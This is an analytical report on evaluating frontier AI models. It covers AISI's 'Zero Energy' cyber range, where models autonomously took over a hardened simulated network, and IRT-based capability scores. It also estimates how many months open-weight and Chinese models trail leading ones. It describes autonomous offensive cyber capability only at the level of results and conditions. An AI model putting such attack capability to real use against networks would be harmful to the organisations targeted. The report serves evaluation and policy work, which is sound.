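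GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received only a goal. AISI said the two Astra models did original security research to reach it, forming ideas, testing them and building tools, and that it had not seen such research in its ranges before.

News reports concentrated on the fastest of 12 runs, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI's technical report gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) objects that this compares making a test with passing it, and that a useful comparison would be between the models and human attackers on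 the same network. AISI has published no human time for Zero Energy.

Several conditions made the task easier than AISI intended or than a real attacker would find it:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what members of the public can do with the released versions.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
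- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. They had no login details, but their position was close to that of an attacker who has already got inside.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and one built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation.

The setup error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI meant to test both breaking in from outside and moving around inside, but the test mainly measured the ability to take control of a well-kept network after an initial breach. The 23 successes therefore provide little evidence about breaking in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

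### What 12 successes in 12 runs can support

A perfect record doesn't prove that a model always succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². The lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.78

With 95% one-sided confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in that setup is therefore at least about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes in 11 runs give a lower limit of 76%. A fault in the computing infrastructure cut its twelfth run short. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the limit to 66%, but AISI reasonably excluded it because the fault was unrelated to the model.

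To support a claim of 95% reliability, a model would need 59 successes in a row. At the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, those runs would cost about $10,000, which is little compared with five months of expert work. But they would all be on one network with one set of mistakes in it. Even 1,000 runs would not show how often the model would succeed on a different network, so measuring that would require tests on more networks.

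### What simulated networks leave out

Zero Energy is smaller than most companies' networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines, without the cloud services most organisations now rely on. It also has no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a working business. Thesis9 notes that a small, tidy network has fewer ways in but is also easier to find one's way around.

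Other conditions held the models back, since they had no internet access and no human expert to steer them. Better scaffolds or larger budgets might also have improved the results. AISI regards the results as the minimum these models can do in that environment. It would be wrong to lower the result for the favourable conditions without raising it for the unfavourable ones, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

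Test results depend heavily on the target. In Irregular's September test, GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but had no success against fully hardened targets. AISI's range was also hardened, and the same model solved it every time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no standard definition, the testers may have allowed different amounts of time, and the model had a head start in Zero Energy. Still, someone who read only one of the reports would form a very different view of the model from someone who read only the other.

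The most important gap is the lack of defenders. A model that takes 15 hours and sets off dozens of alarms would succeed on Zero Energy but might last only minutes against an alert security team. Models' ability to avoid detection doesn't seem to have improved along with their other abilities. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the two models were far apart on Zero Energy. Single-skill tasks are only a rough guide to performance in a long operation, but these scores are a reason not to assume that a model that succeeds without defenders would also succeed against them.

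AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Such tests will be more realistic but harder to compare over time, because a model's score will depend partly on who is defending. Human defenders get tired and learn from earlier runs. An AI defender stays the same only if testers keep using the same version, and that version will look weak after a year of progress. To measure a trend, a programme should use the same defender throughout and run separate tests against the best defence available at the time.

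### Why a sudden pass shows a jump but not a rate

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 0% success rate on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate. These results don't show how fast ability improved over those two months, because scores at the two ends of the scale give only a minimum for the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been one obstacle short of a solution or nowhere near one, and GPT-6 Astra may have had barely enough skill or far more than it needed.

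Scores on long tests tend to jump like this even when ability grows smoothly. Suppose a model has to pass 32 steps in a row and has the same chance at each. If that chance is 90%, it will finish 3% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% would look like a modest improvement on single tasks, but the model would then finish 72% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, but the pattern helps explain why a range can be nearly impossible for one model and easy for the next.

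All three models came from one company, OpenAI. Thesis9 describes Sol as the company's cheaper line, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between product lines rather than two months of progress. AISI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Models that always succeed can still be compared by time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 64% less time and cost 61% less. Testers could also bring scores back below 100% by applying a limit on time or cost to the recorded runs. With a limit of 15.4 hours, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in about half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra probably in far fewer. But prices and running speeds depend partly on the developer's business decisions, so the number of tokens used is a better measure for a long series of evaluations.

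Some decisions need only a yes or no answer. In OpenAI's safety framework, one criterion for "Critical", the top level of cyber capability, is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to place the models at that level. The range couldn't show how quickly models had got there, but the decision didn't depend on that.

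### Joining an old series to a new one

A new test starts a new series of scores, and the old trend ends unless testers link the two series. The simplest way to link them is to run several models on both tests. In the invented example below, three models have taken both tests, and a fourth, which is too capable for the old test, has taken only the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old test, log-odds | New test, log-odds |
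|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 | −2 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 | −1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| D | Not run | 73% | 3 (calculated) | 1 |

On the log-odds scale, every model that took both tests scores 2 lower on the new one, so the new test is harder by that amount. Adding 2 to model D's result places it at 3 on the old scale, or about 95%. The old trend line can therefore continue past the point where the old test stopped being useful. Adding a fixed number of percentage points to the raw scores would not have worked, because the gap between the two tests is 38 points for models A and C but 46 for model B.

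The method works only if the gap is about the same for every shared model. If it were 2 for model A but 0.5 for model C, the new test would probably be measuring a different mix of skills, and no single correction would work. This could easily happen when testers add defenders, since a careless but inventive model might do well on an undefended range and badly on a defended one. If the gaps differ this much, it is more honest to publish two series and mark the break.

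The shared models also need intermediate scores on both tests. Zero Energy doesn't meet that condition yet, because all three of its published results are 0% or 100%, which have infinite log-odds. Even if AISI ran the same three models on The Last Ones, it could say only that Zero Energy's difficulty lies between the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. Zero Energy is the hardest of a series of harder ranges that AISI has built since April, and results for the same models on the easier ranges in that series would help to estimate the difference.

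Testers can also join two series by carrying some old tasks into the new test. In AISI's narrow suite, for example, 70 of the 96 tasks can be used for comparisons with older models. The shared tasks connect the series only while models still fail some of them, so testers have to add new tasks well before models can solve all the old ones.

An old test remains useful after it becomes too easy for the leading models. In July, the best open-weight model AISI tested stalled well short of the end of The Last Ones, so AISI could still use that range to track models behind the frontier.

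### How long a new test lasts

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results on 1 December. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). After Zero Energy's first use, success rates on it could no longer distinguish the best models.

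A new test can become too easy while people are still building it. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 to 4.7 months, it grows 2.1 to 2.6 times during five months of construction, so a test that is just out of reach at the design stage may be within reach when it opens. To remain unsolved for another year, the test would need to allow for 17 months of growth, with tasks 12 to 26 times as long as the best models can manage when design begins. If those models can complete an attack that takes an expert 20 hours, the new one would have to take about 250 to 530 hours, or 6 to 13 working weeks. Delays, including pauses like the one that stopped AISI's riskiest security tests in August, reduce this margin.

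Every model would at first fail a test aimed that far ahead, and for months testers would be unable to tell which was closest to passing. Partial credit helped The Last Ones avoid this problem. Testers could count the steps each model completed, which let them distinguish Opus 4.6 from weaker models even though none of them could finish the range. A range without a planted route has no ready-made list of steps, but testers can decide in advance which parts of the network count as progress and record how many of them a model controls at the end.

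Testers can also build one network with several levels of difficulty, which is cheaper than building several networks. AISI plans to separate the two starting points in Zero Energy, which is a step towards this, and has said it will improve its existing ranges as well as build new ones. A model could attempt the same network from inside and from outside, first without defenders and then with them. If it always succeeded at the easiest setting and always failed at the hardest, the settings in between would show roughly where its limit lay. When the next model passed one of those settings, testers could switch on another defence without waiting five months for a new range.

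## Combining many tests into one capability score

Each benchmark covers only a few skills and stays useful for a limited time, so officials have to combine results from many of them to judge a model's overall capability. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it reported results from 13 performance benchmarks separately, which was enough because the best American model led on almost all of them. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) also gave each model a single score.

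### Why a plain average misleads

An average can rank models wrongly when they don't all have scores on the same benchmarks. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, averaged 72.8% across the eight benchmarks where it has a score, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 72.1% across nine. But DeepSeek matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks they share. Its average is lower only because it includes a 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-5.4 mini has no score there because its run had technical problems.

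Averaging only the shared benchmarks would fix this comparison, putting DeepSeek ahead by 75.4% to 72.8%. It wouldn't work for a long trend, because models released years apart may have no tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gathers 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

Saturated tests cause a different problem, because they shrink the gaps between models' averages. GPT-5.5 averaged 86.6% on the nine benchmarks, 14 points more than DeepSeek. If CAISI added ten easy tests on which both models scored 97%, the gap would shrink to 7 points, even though neither model had changed.

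### How CAISI fits ability and difficulty

CAISI's method comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a question, θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, on every question. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's time horizons use the same theory. However, METR sets a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it.

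A computer starts with guesses for each model's ability and each question's difficulty. From these it calculates how likely each model was to solve each question it attempted, then compares this with the actual results. It raises the ability estimates of models that solved more questions than expected, and the difficulty estimates of questions that models failed more often than expected. It repeats these adjustments until no further change would make the observed results more probable. This is the standard method, though CAISI says only that it obtained the best fit.

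A missing result does little harm under item response theory (IRT), because IRT estimates a model's ability from the questions it did attempt and uses other models' results to estimate how hard those questions were. This extends to many tests the method of linking an old test to a new one through models that took both. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) supports this use of IRT, reporting that plain averages become less reliable as more results are missing and the tests differ more in difficulty. However, its data for areas other than language models came from a simulation built on an IRT formula, which gave IRT an advantage.

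The standard fit sets an AI model's ability to the value at which the number of questions the formula predicts it would solve equals the number it did solve. If every AI model attempted the same questions, the one-parameter model would therefore rank them in the same order as an average with the same weights, but the distances between their scores would differ.

CAISI gave equal weight to its five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Without these weights, the 285 computer security challenges would count almost ten times as much as a mathematics set with 30 problems. For the nine benchmarks in CAISI's published table, the rule gives 20% each to the single cyber and abstract reasoning tests, 10% to each software and science test, and just under 7% to each mathematics test. Individual benchmarks had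 different shares in the full fit, which used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

### What a 460-point lead means

CAISI converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given question:

odds ratio = 3^(lead in points ÷ 200)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means its odds of solving a question are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. On a question that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success.

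| Difficulty of the question | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | Claude Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 58% |
| Medium | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 96% | 99% |

The same lead produces a gap of 48 percentage points on the hard question and 9 on the easy one. By accounting for this difference, the method avoids penalising a strong model for taking easy tests.

The factor of 12.5 applies to single questions and is too large for benchmark averages. If half the questions in a benchmark were like the hard one in the table and half like the easy one, DeepSeek would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. The odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only 3.7. The real results look similar. On PortBench, CAISI's test of rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

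CAISI's 95% margins are 28 points either way for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, far less than the gap between them. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with a margin of 46. It differs from DeepSeek by 51 points, and if the errors are independent, the margin on that difference is about 54, so the scores don't establish which is better. These margins also depend on the formula being right. NIST notes that, in general, statistical models can give more precise estimates than simple averages, but only by adding assumptions.

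### Which benchmarks separate the models

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 39 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
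| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

Computer security, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for nearly all of the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. The mathematics tests consist of high-school competition problems, and every model in CAISI's table scored at least 90% on each test. At that level, the ranking of models is mostly due to chance. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported SMT scores of 95.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and 97.8% for GLM-5.2, although Mythos Preview was far ahead on software and cyber tests. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on it and DeepSeek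 V4 Pro scored 90.4%.

Equal weights therefore don't give the domains equal influence. If each domain counts for a fifth, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 20 percentage points on average across the nine benchmarks. Cyber contributes 39% of that lead, abstract reasoning 33%, PortBench 17%, and the other six benchmarks 11%. This is only a rough guide to the IRT scores, which also use older benchmarks.

### Choosing tests in advance and keeping some private

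DeepSeek's technical report had made V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests, so both sides' scores could be accurate.

CAISI said that it had committed to its suite of benchmarks beforehand and hadn't chosen them by their results. This rules out running 30 tests and keeping the nine on which American models do best. The suite could still be unbalanced, because testers may know in advance which skills favour which developers. The commitment also covers only the choice of benchmarks, not which results each chart shows. One chart in the evaluation includes only the benchmarks on which DeepSeek trails, so the table of all nine is a better guide.

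Testers keep a held-out benchmark's questions private to prevent models from training on them. CAISI had two such benchmarks, PortBench and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside organisations may have seen. *How far behind are open models* suggests that this protection matters, since it found that open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on nine public ones.

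That difference doesn't prove that developers trained on the public tests, since the private ones may also measure different skills. DeepSeek scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini's scores were almost the same, at 73% and 41%, so PortBench may be harder for models at this level. One drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check the questions for errors. CAISI said it would publish a detailed description of PortBench later.

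### How well the assumptions hold

Opus 4.6 has a 199-point lead over DeepSeek on the capability score, and it was 14 to 17 points ahead on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Yet DeepSeek did better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics sets, which would not happen, except by chance, if ability had only one dimension. Its advantages there were only 1 to 5 points, so some of them could be luck, but other research also finds distinct strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than a single ability score predicted, and worse on one that used images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separated ability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older kinds of question answering.

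A single number can still be a good summary. Ho and colleagues found that it explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks for which they had more than 40 scores. But an official worried about cyberattacks should have a score that doesn't include school mathematics. In July, CAISI fitted a separate cyber score. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall, but in cyber it was similar to Opus 4.6, which is newer than GPT-5.2.

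Equal weights are a policy choice, and no statistical test can show that mathematics and computer security deserve the same weight. The way testers group tests into domains matters just as much. Abstract reasoning had one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and mathematics had three, but each domain received a fifth of the weight. If CAISI had put all four benchmarks in one domain and weighted the resulting four domains equally, GPT-5.5's average lead over DeepSeek would have been about 19 points instead of 20. ARC-AGI-2's share of that lead would have fallen from 33% to 11%, and computer security's share would have risen to 52%.

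The one-parameter model also assumes that every question separates strong AI models from weak ones equally well. Real questions differ, and a two-parameter model allows for this by giving each question its own slope. *Position* (2025) points out that such a model can give two systems with the same accuracy different abilities, depending on which questions they missed. But estimating the extra slopes takes a lot of data. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) tested one-, two- and three-parameter versions on 172 AI models and more than 217,000 questions. The more complicated versions predicted missing answers no better, probably because there were too few AI models. CAISI had only 35, so its choice of the simplest version is reasonable.

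Even the simplest version may be unreliable with so few models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models in 18,000 simulated conditions. Methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's set has few models, and their abilities are probably unevenly spread because CAISI concentrates on the frontier. This is another reason to distrust the order of models with similar scores, but it would take a much larger error to reverse a lead of 460 points.

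Other data suggest that the broad ranking holds up. *Messier* (2026) fitted a one-parameter model to a separate collection of results from AI agents and compared its ranking of 74 AI models with Epoch AI's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order, so neighbouring models could still swap places between the two rankings.

CAISI's formula is designed for answers that are either right or wrong, but PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden checks that a program passes. CAISI hasn't explained how it fitted those scores. The formula also doesn't account for guessing, and a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. This matters little for the newest models, but it could make the oldest ones look better than they are, which would make a long-term trend look flatter.

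The cyber score needs the most caution. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the 285 challenges and used IRT to estimate its results on the rest, giving 32% overall. The estimate is reasonable if DeepSeek's results on the sample and the known difficulty of the other challenges are enough to predict how it would have done on them. If the calculation also used DeepSeek's ability in other domains, it partly assumed what the test was meant to measure. CAISI did not report the sample size or whether the calculation used other domains. The July report gives standard errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points for the other models on this test, but none for DeepSeek.

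The gap would remain even if this score were wrong. If DeepSeek's true cyber score were 46%, the same as Opus 4.6's, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek in the weighted average would fall from 20 points to about 17.

### Criticism and CAISI's later account

The most detailed published criticism came two weeks after the evaluation. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that the large difference in scores came from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. They pointed out that PortBench was private, that CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and that CAISI had run only part of the cyber test for DeepSeek.

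The gap comes from a few tests, as critics say, but that doesn't make it false. Most of the other benchmarks are too easy to show much difference between these models. CAISI also averaged ARC-AGI-2 results the same way for every model, so its scoring affects comparisons with the leaderboard more than comparisons within its own table. The main weakness is that the size of the lead depends on so few tests. If CAISI had used a different reasoning test on which DeepSeek trailed by 10 points instead of 33, the weighted lead would have fallen from 20 points to about 15.

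Brand and Lambert also objected that CAISI tests models in a simple agent with a fixed budget, while developers train them to work in full coding tools such as Claude Code. As evidence that simple setups understate what models can do, they cited the conversion of Bun, a widely used programming tool, to another programming language, which changed a million lines of code. Fixed setups usually have this drawback, and it doesn't show that CAISI's tests favour American models, since better tools might help American and other models equally. Brand thinks the real gap is smaller than Lambert does.

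To guard against an unfair setup, CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond result to check for errors. That check can't rule out problems that appear only in long agent tasks, because GPQA consists of short questions. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests in its July report, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

In May, CAISI promised to publish a fuller account of its method soon. The July report has a one-page appendix that repeats the formula and describes how CAISI draws its trend lines. It doesn't mention weights, explain the estimated cyber score or respond to the criticism. When AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 later that month, CAISI again used a combined cyber score and referred readers to earlier reports for the details.

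The July report also restates the scale, with 400 points multiplying the odds by 10. This is the usual Elo convention. On this scale 200 points multiply the odds by 3.16, so the May figure of 3 was probably rounded. A 460-point lead would multiply the odds by 14 instead of 12.5, but GPT-5.5's chance on the medium question would still be about 93%.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI publishes a similar score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It uses each model's average score on a benchmark, where CAISI uses results on individual questions. This lets it include many tests for which nobody has published question-level results. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope for each benchmark:

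expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slopes differ a good deal. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. This is consistent with CAISI's assumption that all questions separate models equally well, because a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions will have a shallow slope even if each question separates models well.

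A benchmark's influence on Epoch AI's index depends on the fit and on how many similar tests are in the collection, because Epoch AI doesn't set weights by domain. Ho and colleagues, who developed the original version, note that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. CAISI's rule prevents this within a domain. Epoch AI also relies partly on scores that developers report, which may be selective, though its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce that bias. Brand and Lambert report that open-weight models have trailed by three to seven months on Epoch AI's index since early 2025, compared with the eight months CAISI gave for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

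The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis, who argues that AI ability has no proper scale, disputes this and compares the index to IQ. CAISI's points have a clearer meaning because they describe the odds of solving a question, but they apply only to questions like those in its suite.

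A combined score can reveal a change in the pace of progress that is hard to see in tests that quickly become too easy. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling of that pace and found that their method could usually detect it within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend using it to decide what to investigate further.

Adding new results can also change old scores, because both organisations estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. Between its May and July reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its suite and added ExploitBench. Scores in the two reports therefore aren't directly comparable, and anyone plotting a trend should take every point from the same fit.

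## Measuring how many months one group of models trails another

On CAISI's combined score, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but an official deciding when a defence must be ready needs that gap in months. The capability lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a matching model in another group. Testers usually compare open-weight models with closed-weight ones, or Chinese models with American ones.

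Officials want this figure mainly to estimate how much warning defenders will have. Anthropic counted on such a delay in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that this head start helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

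The figure also matters for competition with China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists near-frontier performance among the reasons American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The think tank put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind, a range too wide to plan with.

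### Two ways to count the months

The simplest method is to find the newest leading model that the trailing model matches or beats, then subtract the release dates. Suppose leading models scored 40% in January and 60% in May, and an open-weight model scores 50% in July. It beats the January model but not the May one, so its lag is between two and six months. A tester who compares it only with the January model would report six months, the top of that range.

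The other method fits a trend line to the leaders' scores and measures the horizontal distance from the newcomer to that line:

lag = (leaders' trend on the newcomer's release date − newcomer's score) ÷ leaders' monthly gain

In the example, the leaders gain 5 points a month and their trend line is at 70% in July, so the lag is (70 − 50) ÷ 5, or four months. If each group has a trend line, testers can measure the distance between the two lines, but that distance depends on where they measure it unless the lines are parallel.

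CAISI fits a straight line to the scores of models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1. The line smooths out the effect of any single release, but it assumes steady progress, and progress in CAISI's May scores was far from steady. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, about the level of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Opus 4.6 scored 999 six months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 less than three months after that. The leaders gained about 33 points a month in the first period and about 100 a month in the second. A 50-point error in DeepSeek's score would change its estimated lag by a month and a half at the slower rate and two weeks at the faster one.

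Small tests can make the lag look shorter than it is. Testers usually say that two models match when they can't detect a difference, and on a small test a new model from the trailing group may be indistinguishable from several leading models. Picking the newest of those leading models gives the shortest lag. On a cyber range with ten attempts per model, even the difference between one success and six just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

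The best open-weight model's lag is smallest on its release date, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. This growth matters to anyone asking how far behind open models are today, but not for estimating warning time, which runs from one release to another.

### Four answers for DeepSeek V4 Pro

Different tests gave very different lags for the same model.

| Test | Closest match | Lag |
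|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, a cyber range | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's combined score | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

DeepSeek and CAISI reached different figures mainly because they chose different tests. On CAISI's three mathematics tests alone, the lag would also have been two months or less. CAISI's eight-month figure relies heavily on tests that DeepSeek's report left out, such as PortBench.

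The two AISI results differ because the narrow tasks are self-contained, while the range requires a model to keep one plan going throughout. AISI says it can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep working on a long task. AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence.

The range also gives only a minimum lag. DeepSeek did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at computer security even then. The leading models had therefore passed DeepSeek's level before Sonnet 4.5 was released.

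Which of the four figures is most useful depends on the question. An official worried about attacks on company networks should look first at the range, despite its limited data. One deciding whether Chinese models can replace American ones in general office work would learn more from the combined score.

### AISI's study of open-weight models

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag comes mostly from GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at computer security when AISI ran its tests. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. Both models are about four months older, which gave the low end of the estimate. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and this gave the high end. AISI's earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of open-weight models released between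 January and September 2025.

An average can hide the reason for a lag, as GLM-5.2's progress through The Last Ones shows. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 and was only four months behind until step 11, where it stalled.

AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. An attacker with time and money could also retrain the weights. The true lag may therefore be shorter than 4 to 7 months, but AISI's simple setup also lowers closed models' performance, so its effect on the gap is uncertain. The study covers only computer security. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind on biology tasks as well, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

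### What a matching model costs

A follower that is much cheaper than the model it matches can make a capability more widely available. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, using only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

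Much of DeepSeek's advantage probably comes from its low price for text that a model has already processed. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of the text in a long run is repeated. In May, DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens of repeated text, compared with 7.5 cents for GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI found a much smaller cost difference because it compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, while AISI used the closed model that DeepSeek had matched. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In September 2025, CAISI had found one American model 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. Chinese models have therefore become more competitive on price since then, but a factor of 45 greatly exaggerates what a buyer would save by switching to DeepSeek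 today.

An attacker using a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money. One Opus run on the range costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same place every time, but they help a great deal if each attempt has a small chance of success.

### CAISI's series on Chinese models

Since September 2025, CAISI has tested one leading Chinese model after another.

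| Model | Published | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall (6 months older) and Opus 4.6 in cyber (4 months older) |
| Kimi K3, tested with AISI | July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for leading US models |

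The first two reports gave no lag in months, but readers can work out limits on it from the scores and release dates. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored lower than Anthropic's Opus 4 on both cyber benchmarks and on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4 had come out in May, so the lag on those tests was more than five months. On SMT, a mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, which had come out only three months earlier.

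The size of the lag depends on which groups testers compare. In the same report, CAISI tested two open-weight models on Cybench, a set of security exercises. Kimi K2 Thinking, which is Chinese, scored 40.0%, and gpt-oss, which is American, scored 49.5%. On that test, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones therefore differed from the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. The two lags have since been closer, because the leading open-weight models that AISI and CAISI have tested in 2026 are Chinese.

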